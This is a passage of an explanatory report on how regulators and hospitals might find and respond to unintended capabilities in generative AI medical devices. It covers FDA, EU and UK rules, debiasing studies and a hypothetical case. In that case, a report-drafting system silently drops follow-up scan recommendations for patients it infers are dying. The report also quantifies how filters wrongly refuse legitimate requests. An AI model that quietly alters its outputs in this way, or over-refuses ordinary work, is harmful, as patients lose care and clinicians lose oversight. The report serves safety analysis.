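In question 18, FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics argues strongly that it should. A study before release covers one version and one group of patients, often months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring follows the product through updates and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has an interest in the answer, because it is a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, and its author proposed the same exchange to FDA's advisory committee in 2024.

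If FDA accepted smaller studies before release, more patients could be exposed to dangerous errors. If a product makes such an error in 1 of every 200 outputs, a study of 1,000 cases has a 99% chance of including at least one, compared with about 78% for a study of 300. Reviewing 700 outputs in the first month of use would give a 97% chance of including one, but if the product produced 20,000 outputs that month, about 100 would contain the error. Monitoring would probably detect the problem, but only after patients had been exposed to it.

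The argument for monitoring is stronger for capabilities that arise after release. If the manufacturer had no plan to connect laboratory results to the drafting system, even a study of 100,000 X-rays could not have shown that the system would predict death once it received them. But monitoring only the fixed list is not enough to justify less testing before release. That would require a review of sampled outputs for unexpected conclusions and a re-test after each new data connection, and FDA would need the power to enforce both.

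Lenz thinks the FDA's ideas for testing before release fit existing processes, while those for monitoring may require new authority. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* goes further and predicts that the approach as a whole would almost certainly need changes to the law. Lenz adds that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data from after release to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to let companies defer those questions.

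### Who should be responsible

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI*, an article on the responses, counts more than 500 and describes their advice as competing. They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that these companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The argument is right about the model, since a hospital seldom has the embeddings or the version history. It is less convincing about combinations of data, because the hospital decides what to connect and holds the records needed to check the result. If the companies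 alone were responsible, they would need hospitals to report every new connection and share linked data for testing.

Arnold & Porter notes that FDA is asking how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others. Liability complicates the division. FDA is considering the average clinician's performance as a possible standard for judging products, but Digital Health Insights finds it unclear how this would fit with legal responsibility when a patient is harmed. A hospital might avoid looking for new capabilities if finding one made it liable for something the manufacturer had built.

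Researchers such as Dolin and colleagues have asked for more formal monitoring than industry has. In responses to the 2025 request, patients called for stronger reporting, which would give outsiders more to examine. Neither proposal would by itself extend the duty to monitor beyond known tasks, so a rule meant to cover new capabilities would have to say so explicitly.

Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that Rick Abramson, the head of FDA's digital health centre, said in August that the agency aimed to turn the responses into "formal policy guidance", both on generative AI in general and on narrower topics. This may take a while. According to Covington, FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later.

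### European Union

One provision of European device law goes further than any of the American duties. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to gather and analyse data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its life, which normally includes following up its clinical use. The aims of that follow-up, listed in Annex XIV, include identifying emergent risks and "possible systematic misuse or off-label use", so that the manufacturer can check whether the device's stated purpose is still correct.

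If doctors regularly asked the drafting system for prognoses, a European manufacturer would therefore be expected to find out. It would then have to consider whether the intended purpose still described the product (see the next section). Because this duty depends on how the system is used, it would not help the manufacturer find a capability that nobody had noticed, or an inference that affected drafts without appearing in them.

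Manufacturers of moderate- and high-risk devices must also write safety reports, every year for the higher classes and at least every two years for class IIa. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner if a patient has died or the public is at serious risk. Incidents include malfunctions, declines in performance, undesirable side-effects and inadequate information from the manufacturer. Inadequate information could include instructions that fail to mention a harmful inference, although that reading seems to be untested.

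The EU AI Act adds a second set of duties for high-risk systems, which include most AI devices that need an outside body's review. Under Article 72, the provider must collect data on the system's performance throughout its life and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which is unusual among monitoring rules. The Act also requires that high-risk systems can log events automatically, and hospitals must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. These logs could support the searches described in the previous section, but the Act does not require anyone to search them for new inferences.

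These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The 2026 Omnibus postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices. Other high-risk systems have until 2 December 2027. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices out of the group to which most of the high-risk duties apply directly.

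Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required suppliers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' "capabilities and limitations" well. This is the nearest thing in any of these laws to a duty to disclose capabilities. It concerns what the supplier knows about the model in general, so a supplier that has never tested its model on ECGs and blood results together will have nothing to disclose about that combination.

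Suppliers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them for systemic risks. The Commission's code of practice for these suppliers names four such risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Inferring a patient's race or prognosis is not among them. A supplier could therefore run extensive capability tests to satisfy the Act without learning anything about the inferences that matter to a hospital.

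### United Kingdom

In Great Britain, new rules on monitoring medical devices after they go on sale took effect on 16 June 2025. They require manufacturers to have a surveillance plan and to review the results periodically. A manufacturer must normally report a serious incident to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) within 15 days. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation instead.

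The British rules, like the European ones, start from a device's performance and safety. A surveillance plan that collects user comments could reveal a new use, as complaints and logs can, and the manufacturer would then have to assess any risk it found. But the rules do not require the manufacturer to test for inferences that have caused no incident and drawn no comment. A British hospital that wants such tests would do better to require them in its purchase contract.

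### What a regulator would need to test for itself

To look for capabilities without relying on the manufacturer, a regulator would need a running copy of the deployed configuration, including a hospital's prompts and data connections. It would also need patients' X-rays, ECGs, notes and laboratory results, in a form it could link to each other and to later outcomes. Finally, it would need a history of versions and connections to establish when the product acquired a capability.

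| Needed for testing | FDA | EU authorities | MHRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy of the deployed configuration | Not routinely; sees the manufacturer's test results | Not routinely; can demand access to a device where justified | Not routinely; can investigate a product |
| Linked data of several types | Claims and some health records, mainly for drug safety | National records, with wider access due from 2029 | GP records linked to hospital and death records |
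| Version history | Manufacturer's change records, on inspection | Technical documentation, on request | Technical documentation, on request |

No regulator in the table appears to have all three in a form suitable for these tests. Access to a device helps little if the authority receives the manufacturer's standard version, without the feeds a hospital has added. The manufacturer's change records may also omit unannounced changes to a rented foundation model, and they will not show a new laboratory feed unless the hospital has reported it.

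The MHRA in some ways has the best access to data, because it runs the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a research service that links coded general practice records to hospital admissions and deaths. The service could supply labels for whether a patient died within a year, but it does not hold the X-rays and ECG signals that the drafting system would need as inputs. In the EU, the European Health Data Space should make many kinds of health data available to regulators and researchers from March 2029, under national permits.

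The AI Act will give European authorities stronger access to high-risk systems, including their documentation, their training and test data, and their source code if other checks prove insufficient. The Commission can already evaluate a general-purpose model itself, through a programming interface if necessary. Both powers are for checking compliance with the Act, so an authority would have to connect a capability test to one of the Act's requirements, such as accuracy or risk management. For a general-purpose model, the Commission could also use its power to investigate systemic risks.

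FDA has relevant expertise even without such access. Its summary of an earlier meeting describes work by Aldo Badano's team on automated ways to check the conclusions that generative products write for radiology reports. These methods check factual accuracy, but a program that can split a report into claims and check each one could also flag claims that go beyond the product's intended use.

Regulators are unlikely to test every product themselves. Paragon Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) proposes that FDA inspect only devices whose outputs give objective grounds for concern, and it cites former commissioner Robert Califf's view that FDA cannot oversee AI after release on its own. Targeted inspection would save effort, but a capability that causes no visible inconsistency would not trigger an inspection. Random checks would help. For example, FDA could choose ten hospitals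 at random each year and send each a sealed set of questions about inferences outside the product's intended use. Staff would run the questions on local patients' data through the installed product, once with all data sources connected and once with each source removed, and return only the scores and version numbers. FDA would learn about real configurations without collecting patients' X-rays.

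## What to do when a new capability is found

After a positive test or a strange output, overseers have to confirm the capability on new patients and find out whether it reaches users or changes what the system writes. They then weigh harm against benefit, choose a response, and record and report it. Confirmation can take months, so the hospital should restrict the system in the meantime if the possible harm is serious. It can lift the restriction if the finding is false.

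### Confirming the finding

The team should first write down a claim that a test could disprove, for example that the system predicts death within a year with an AUC of at least 0.75 when its X-ray, laboratory and notes feeds are connected. Someone who did not run the original test should then repeat it on patients the team had set aside. The result may still depend on the hospital's own scanners or practices, so a manufacturer that plans to act on it for all its customers should also ask a second hospital to repeat the test.

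The team should also compare the system with a simpler prediction. If age and the main diagnosis alone give an AUC of 0.80, a system that reaches 0.81 gives a doctor almost no new information. AUC measures only how well the system ranks patients, and a system can rank them well while estimating many of their risks at twice the true value. So the team also has to check calibration, which is whether the predicted risks match what happens. If the system is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients with a predicted 20% risk of dying will die.

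### Whether the capability has any effect

A confirmed capability may not affect patients yet. To find out, the team prompts the product for the inference, searches the logs for cases where it appeared without being requested, and swaps inputs to see whether the wording of ordinary outputs changes. If only a probe can recover the inference, the hospital can probably leave the product unchanged and restrict who receives its embeddings.

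The team can then replace its original guess about severity with evidence. It needs to know how many patients the capability affects, what doctors do differently because of it, and whether anyone could undo a mistake. A system that sometimes mentions thin bones may lead to an unnecessary bone scan. Leaving out follow-up for sicker patients is more serious, even if it happens less often, because it can delay a cancer diagnosis.

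### Choosing a response

| Response | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it and watch | Keeps a harmless or weak capability from using up staff time | Staff may come to rely on it |
| Warn users | Quick and cheap | Advertises the capability; does nothing about hidden influence |
| Block the request or output | Needs no retraining | Leaves the capability in the model; refuses some legitimate requests |
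| Disconnect an input | The hospital can do it alone, at once | Loses whatever the input was for |
| Retrain | Can weaken the capability itself | Slow and often incomplete; may change other abilities |
| Withdraw the version | Returns users to a product with a known record | Brings back old faults; useless if new data caused the capability |
| Validate it and seek clearance | Patients may benefit | Expensive and slow; the capability may fail the study |

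A hospital can combine these responses, for instance by disconnecting an input while the manufacturer retrains the model. Whatever it chooses, it should record the claim, the deployed configuration, the evidence, the decision, who made it and when they will review it. It should also record findings that failed confirmation.

Armoundas and Singh recommend a central registry where manufacturers and users report the errors of generative devices. The registry would need a separate category for correct inferences that nobody wanted, since these are not errors. Other hospitals with the same product and data connections would then know what to test.

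### What a block leaves in place

When a manufacturer blocks an output, the model still makes the inference. A user may get the blocked information by rephrasing the question, another product built on the same model may output it, and the inference can affect the wording of drafts. Training the model to refuse has a similar limit, because a probe may still recover the information.

Blocks also stop legitimate work. A filter for phrases such as "end-stage" would catch some questions about prognosis, but it would also stop a radiologist from asking whether fluid in the lungs fits a patient's end-stage kidney disease. Suppose 200 of 20,000 monthly requests are for a prognosis, and the filter blocks 90% of these and 2% of the rest. It would refuse 180 requests correctly and 396 wrongly, so more than two thirds of its refusals would be mistakes. FDA's proposed benchmarks would check for excessive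 refusals. Innolitics advises manufacturers to constrain inputs as well as outputs. For example, a drafting system could offer a menu of permitted requests instead of an open text box. This avoids most false refusals, but users lose the flexibility they may have bought a generative product for.

### Evidence on removing race, sex and age

Retraining is the only response in the table meant to remove a capability from the model. Researchers have mostly tried it on demographic traits, to make diagnoses fairer. Reducing how much a model encodes these traits often helps, with little loss in AUC, but removing them completely is hard and can cause new errors.

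The largest experiment is in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), the study that MIT described. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR to detect heart enlargement, fluid around the lungs, collapsed lungs or the absence of disease. Some training methods gave more weight to under-represented groups. In others, called adversarial methods, a second network tries to identify the patient's group from the embedding while the main network learns to prevent it.

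After ordinary training, the model's miss rate for enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. The best corrective methods closed this gap while keeping a similar AUC. However, for the "no finding" label, models with more equal error rates tended to have less equal calibration between groups. They also tended to have lower average precision and F1 scores, which measure how reliably a model picks out true cases.

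Models that were fair at one hospital were often less fair at new ones. Yang and colleagues compared 16 combinations of disease and trait. In five, the models that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was only weakly positive. One model trained on CheXpert misclassified sick men and women as healthy at almost the same rate, but on MIMIC-CXR the rate was 3.2 points higher for women.

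A manufacturer usually has to choose a model before it can test at every customer's hospital. Yang and colleagues therefore compared ways of choosing one across 42 combinations of outside dataset, disease and trait. Models that encoded the least demographic information had smaller average fairness gaps than models chosen for being fairest at the original hospital. An adversarial method did best among the training methods.

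Smaller studies also report success. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) removed sex and age from embeddings of 3D CT scans and preserved the accuracy of lung cancer risk prediction, but did not test race. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that image augmentation, which varies the training images, improved fairness and made race harder for AI to detect.

Whether a trait has really gone depends on how hard one looks for it. Askari and Golnari used a method called LEACE, which transforms embeddings so that a linear classifier can no longer recover a trait from the data used to fit the transformation. They then trained new probes on the result, some linear and some small neural networks. For RAD-DINO embeddings of CheXpert X-rays, the AUCs were:

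| Trait | Linear probe, before | Linear probe, after | Neural probe, before | Neural probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.998 | 0.683 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| Race | 0.802 | 0.541 | 0.804 | 0.666 |
| Age | 0.872 | 0.511 | 0.853 | 0.692 |

A manufacturer that used only a linear probe would have concluded that most of the information about sex was gone, even though a slightly more flexible probe could still recover nearly all of it.

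The partial removal still narrowed the gap in missed diagnoses between age groups. With embeddings from another model, BiomedCLIP, the disease classifier had missed disease more often in patients under 40 than in the largest age group. Removal reduced that gap from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell only from 13.6 to 10.1. The AUC for disease fell by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP and 0.01 with RAD-DINO. The difference between Black and White patients on BiomedCLIP also shrank, but the result was too uncertain to count as an improvement. Removal did not protect against membership inference, but shorter training did. On RAD-DINO, stopping after 5 passes through the data instead of 30 reduced the risk as much as switching to a linear classifier, with the same accuracy on disease.

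Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that completely removing group information from a model's embeddings is the wrong goal. If the embeddings have the same distribution in every group, the model must classify the same share of each group as ill. Suppose a disease affects 30% of one group and 10% of another. The error rates of any such model in the two groups would add up to at least 20 percentage points. In general, e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|, where e is a group's error rate and π is the share of the group with the disease.

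A milder approach makes the groups' embeddings alike only among patients with the same diagnosis, so the groups can still differ in how many people are ill. Parikh and colleagues tested both approaches on CheXpert, after removing half of the women who had each disease from the data to create a difference in disease rates. For fluid in the lungs, a probe's AUC for sex fell from 0.98 to about 0.6 with both approaches, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.84 to 0.83. The gap in error rates between the sexes fell from 0.10 to 0.05 with the stricter approach and to 0.02 with the milder one. But predicted risks became less accurate for one sex relative to the other, as the calibration gap rose from 0.01 to 0.10 and 0.07, respectively.

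On X-rays, the stricter approach harmed calibration. It widened error gaps mainly in tables of non-medical data, such as income records, where it also reduced accuracy far more. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits because their methods failed to remove all the encoded information. This would fit Yang and colleagues' results, and it supports the advice to reduce encoding to the lowest level needed for accurate and fair prediction.

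Retraining may also be the wrong remedy for unequal results. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* found no significant racial difference in AUC for any of 117 chest X-ray models within either hospital that recorded race. However, error rates differed between racial groups at the shared decision threshold. Adjusting a threshold is much easier than retraining a model, although separate thresholds would require the hospital to use each patient's race openly.

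None of these experiments tested whether a network's ability to predict a patient's prognosis could be removed. That ability would probably be harder to remove, because the signs of serious illness are also the signs that a patient may die. A network that could not recognise them would be of little use for reading X-rays.

### When a finding changes the intended use

Discovering a capability does not by itself change a product's intended use in law. Armoundas and Singh write that in both the United States and the EU, intended use depends on labelling, claims and functionality. The label gives the declared purpose. Claims include advertising and what a salesperson tells a hospital. Functionality is what the product does for the user, and software that gives diagnostic or treatment recommendations for a particular patient is usually a medical device. They add that a disclaimer, such as OpenAI's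 statement that ChatGPT is not a medical device, is not decisive if the company promotes the product for medical purposes or it functions that way.

FDA's *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), a warning letter to a maker of fitness wristbands, applies this reasoning to a feature that estimated blood pressure. The company called it a wellness feature and added disclaimers. FDA replied that a blood pressure estimate is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. It also pointed to the company's promise of "medical-grade" insights and to a gauge that marked readings in green, yellow and orange. FDA said the disclaimers could not outweigh the design. As evidence that they had not worked, it cited people who were using the feature to monitor their high blood pressure.

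The case ended in the company's favour. According to SGB Online's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, FDA issued new wellness guidance in January 2026 and had closed the matter by late June, after the company changed the feature and its labelling. The closing letter covers only the modified product, so the outcome doesn't show that a disclaimer alone would have been enough.

For the hypothetical drafting system, the clearest change of intended use would be adding a button that displays each patient's risk of death. A sales presentation that promised the estimate would also be strong evidence. A capability that the manufacturer neither displays nor advertises is much weaker evidence. Under FDA's regulation on intended use (21 CFR 801.4), a manufacturer's knowledge that healthcare providers have adopted a new use for a cleared device is not enough by itself to establish a new intended use.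 The hard case is a manufacturer that knowingly improves the system's answers to questions about prognosis while adding "not for prognosis" to the manual. The reasoning in the wristband letter suggests that FDA could find a new intended use despite that disclaimer.

European law defines a device's intended purpose by what the manufacturer states in the label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. Doctors do not change the intended purpose by using the device in a new way, but the manufacturer must consider whether those documents are still accurate. A hospital or company that changes the purpose of a device already on the market can take on the manufacturer's legal duties, so a hospital should be careful about issuing its own instructions for a new use.

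A US manufacturer that wants to offer the new capability would have to submit the new use to FDA with evidence for that use. It cannot add the capability through a predetermined change control plan, because the plan has to stay within the device's intended use. Most changes to a plan also need a new submission, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

### Whether to act on a useful finding

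The hardest decisions are about inferences that might help patients. People who favour disclosure argue that if a system can detect a treatable disease in an X-ray the hospital already has, staying silent harms the patient. Opponents answer that unvalidated warnings lead to needless tests, and that patients who receive no warning may wrongly believe they are healthy.

Several trials support disclosure once researchers have validated the model. In the NOTIFY-1 trial, Alexander Sandhu and colleagues (2023) used AI to find calcium in the heart's arteries on chest CT scans ordered for other reasons. Radiologists confirmed the calcium in 173 of 194 patients. The researchers told half of these patients and their doctors. Six months later, 51% of the notified patients had a statin prescription, compared with 7% of the others. More of the notified patients also had tests for heart disease (15% against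 2%). The trial was too small and short to show whether notification prevented heart attacks.

In a trial with 22,641 adults, Xiaoxi Yao and colleagues (2021) tested a model that detects a weak heart pump from an ordinary ECG. Among patients whose ECG the model flagged, 19.5% received the diagnosis within 90 days if their doctors saw the result, compared with 14.5% if they did not. The share who had a heart ultrasound was also higher, at 49.6% compared with 38.1%, which is a little over two extra scans for each extra diagnosis. That seems reasonable for a harmless scan, but the same number of extra lung biopsies would be harder to justify.

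Even a prediction of death can be useful. Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues (2024) randomised 15,965 hospital patients in a trial of an ECG model that warned doctors when a patient was at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the warning group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The confidence interval only just excluded no effect, so the trial needs repeating.

All three teams tested models built for the purpose, so their results only weakly support acting on a capability newly found in a product. The diabetes model that Lagari and colleagues tested shows what can go wrong. Suppose 3% of 10,000 patients have undiagnosed diabetes, and a model with an AUC of 0.79 wrongly flags 30% of the others. If its scores were normally distributed, it would flag about 220 of the 300 patients with diabetes and 2,910 without it. Only 7% of the warnings would be right, and about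 80 patients with diabetes would get no warning. A doctor could do almost as well with a simple calculation from body-mass index and demographic details.

The FDA's letter on the wristband describes how a reading that is too low can leave someone's high blood pressure untreated. When the doctor later measures a high value, the doctor and patient may both blame the stress of the visit. The danger of false reassurance may be greater when a system mentions a disease only occasionally, because doctors could assume that a patient is healthy when the system doesn't mention the disease.

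If an inexpensive, safe test can check what the system infers and a treatment exists, the hospital should soon start a supervised study that offers the test to flagged patients and a random sample of the rest. If the only way to check is risky, or nothing can be done for the patient, the hospital should wait for stronger evidence. It should also decide when it will contact patients before it tests the system on old records, because a tester may find someone with signs of a dangerous condition that nobody treated.

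### Who decides

Who can respond to a new capability depends on who controls each part of the system. In 2022, Glocker and colleagues studied a foundation model whose supplier did not release its weights. A company using the model could train a classifier on its embeddings but could not change how it produced them. Glocker and colleagues think this arrangement is likely to carry biases into the finished product, and they doubt that even further training of the whole model would reliably remove those biases.

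| Party | What it can decide | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Whether to retrain or retire the foundation model | Reports of what finished products infer |
| Manufacturer | Prompts, filters, product versions and labelling; whether to seek clearance | The supplier's cooperation; hospitals' test results |
| Hospital | Data connections, permitted uses, contact with patients | Technical help; an earlier version to return to |
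| Regulator | Whether a new use needs authorisation; whether to order action | Evidence from all three |

The hospital can act fastest, because it can disconnect an input without anyone else's permission. It should do so if the other parties cannot agree and patients may be at risk. Armoundas and Singh recommend separate plans for changes to a product and for changes in how people use it. They also recommend local boards to judge errors. Such a board could also rule on unexpected capabilities, with the manufacturer present and a patient representative as a member.

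### How the hypothetical case ends

The testing team confirms on patients it had set aside that the drafting system predicts death within a year much better than its separate inputs would suggest. The team then tests whether the prediction affects the drafts. It takes 300 X-rays that each show a small lung nodule and has the system draft a report on each one twice, once with the laboratory results and notes of a patient at low risk of dying and once with those of a patient at high risk. Both patients match the person X-rayed in sex and approximate age, and neither patient's notes mention nodules or a wish to avoid further tests.

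The follow-up scan is recommended in 246 drafts with the low-risk records but only 201 with the high-risk records. Switching from low to high risk removes the recommendation in 57 cases and adds it in 12, a difference far too large for chance. The system omitted these scans without notifying anyone. Doctors sometimes skip them for people who are already dying, but they should make that choice with the patient.

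The hospital disconnects both feeds that day and searches its logs back to March, when the feeds went live. It finds 340 signed reports that describe a nodule and recommend no scan. Radiologists reread them and decide that 90 patients need a scan. One of these patients has a cancer that an earlier scan would probably have caught, so the hospital reports a serious injury to the manufacturer, which reports it to FDA and warns other hospitals that have connected similar data.

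Blocking questions about prognosis would not have changed the drafts. Restoring an earlier version would not have helped either, because the model had not changed. The hospital still wants drafts that take account of infections and past operations, so it and the manufacturer try a feed with only those details. When they repeat the test, 243 drafts recommend a scan with low-risk records and 237 with high-risk ones. The difference could be due to chance, but a real drop of about 5 percentage points is also possible. The manufacturer therefore adds a fixed rule outside the model that puts the standard recommendation in any draft describing a nodule above a set size. The recommendation stays unless the radiologist deletes it.

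The hospital's palliative care doctors think the estimate could help them reach patients sooner. The manufacturer agrees to study it at several hospitals as a separate function that shows doctors the risk so they can question it, and to apply to the FDA if the results hold up. Until then, the manufacturer blocks requests for a prognosis and counts how many legitimate questions the block also stops.
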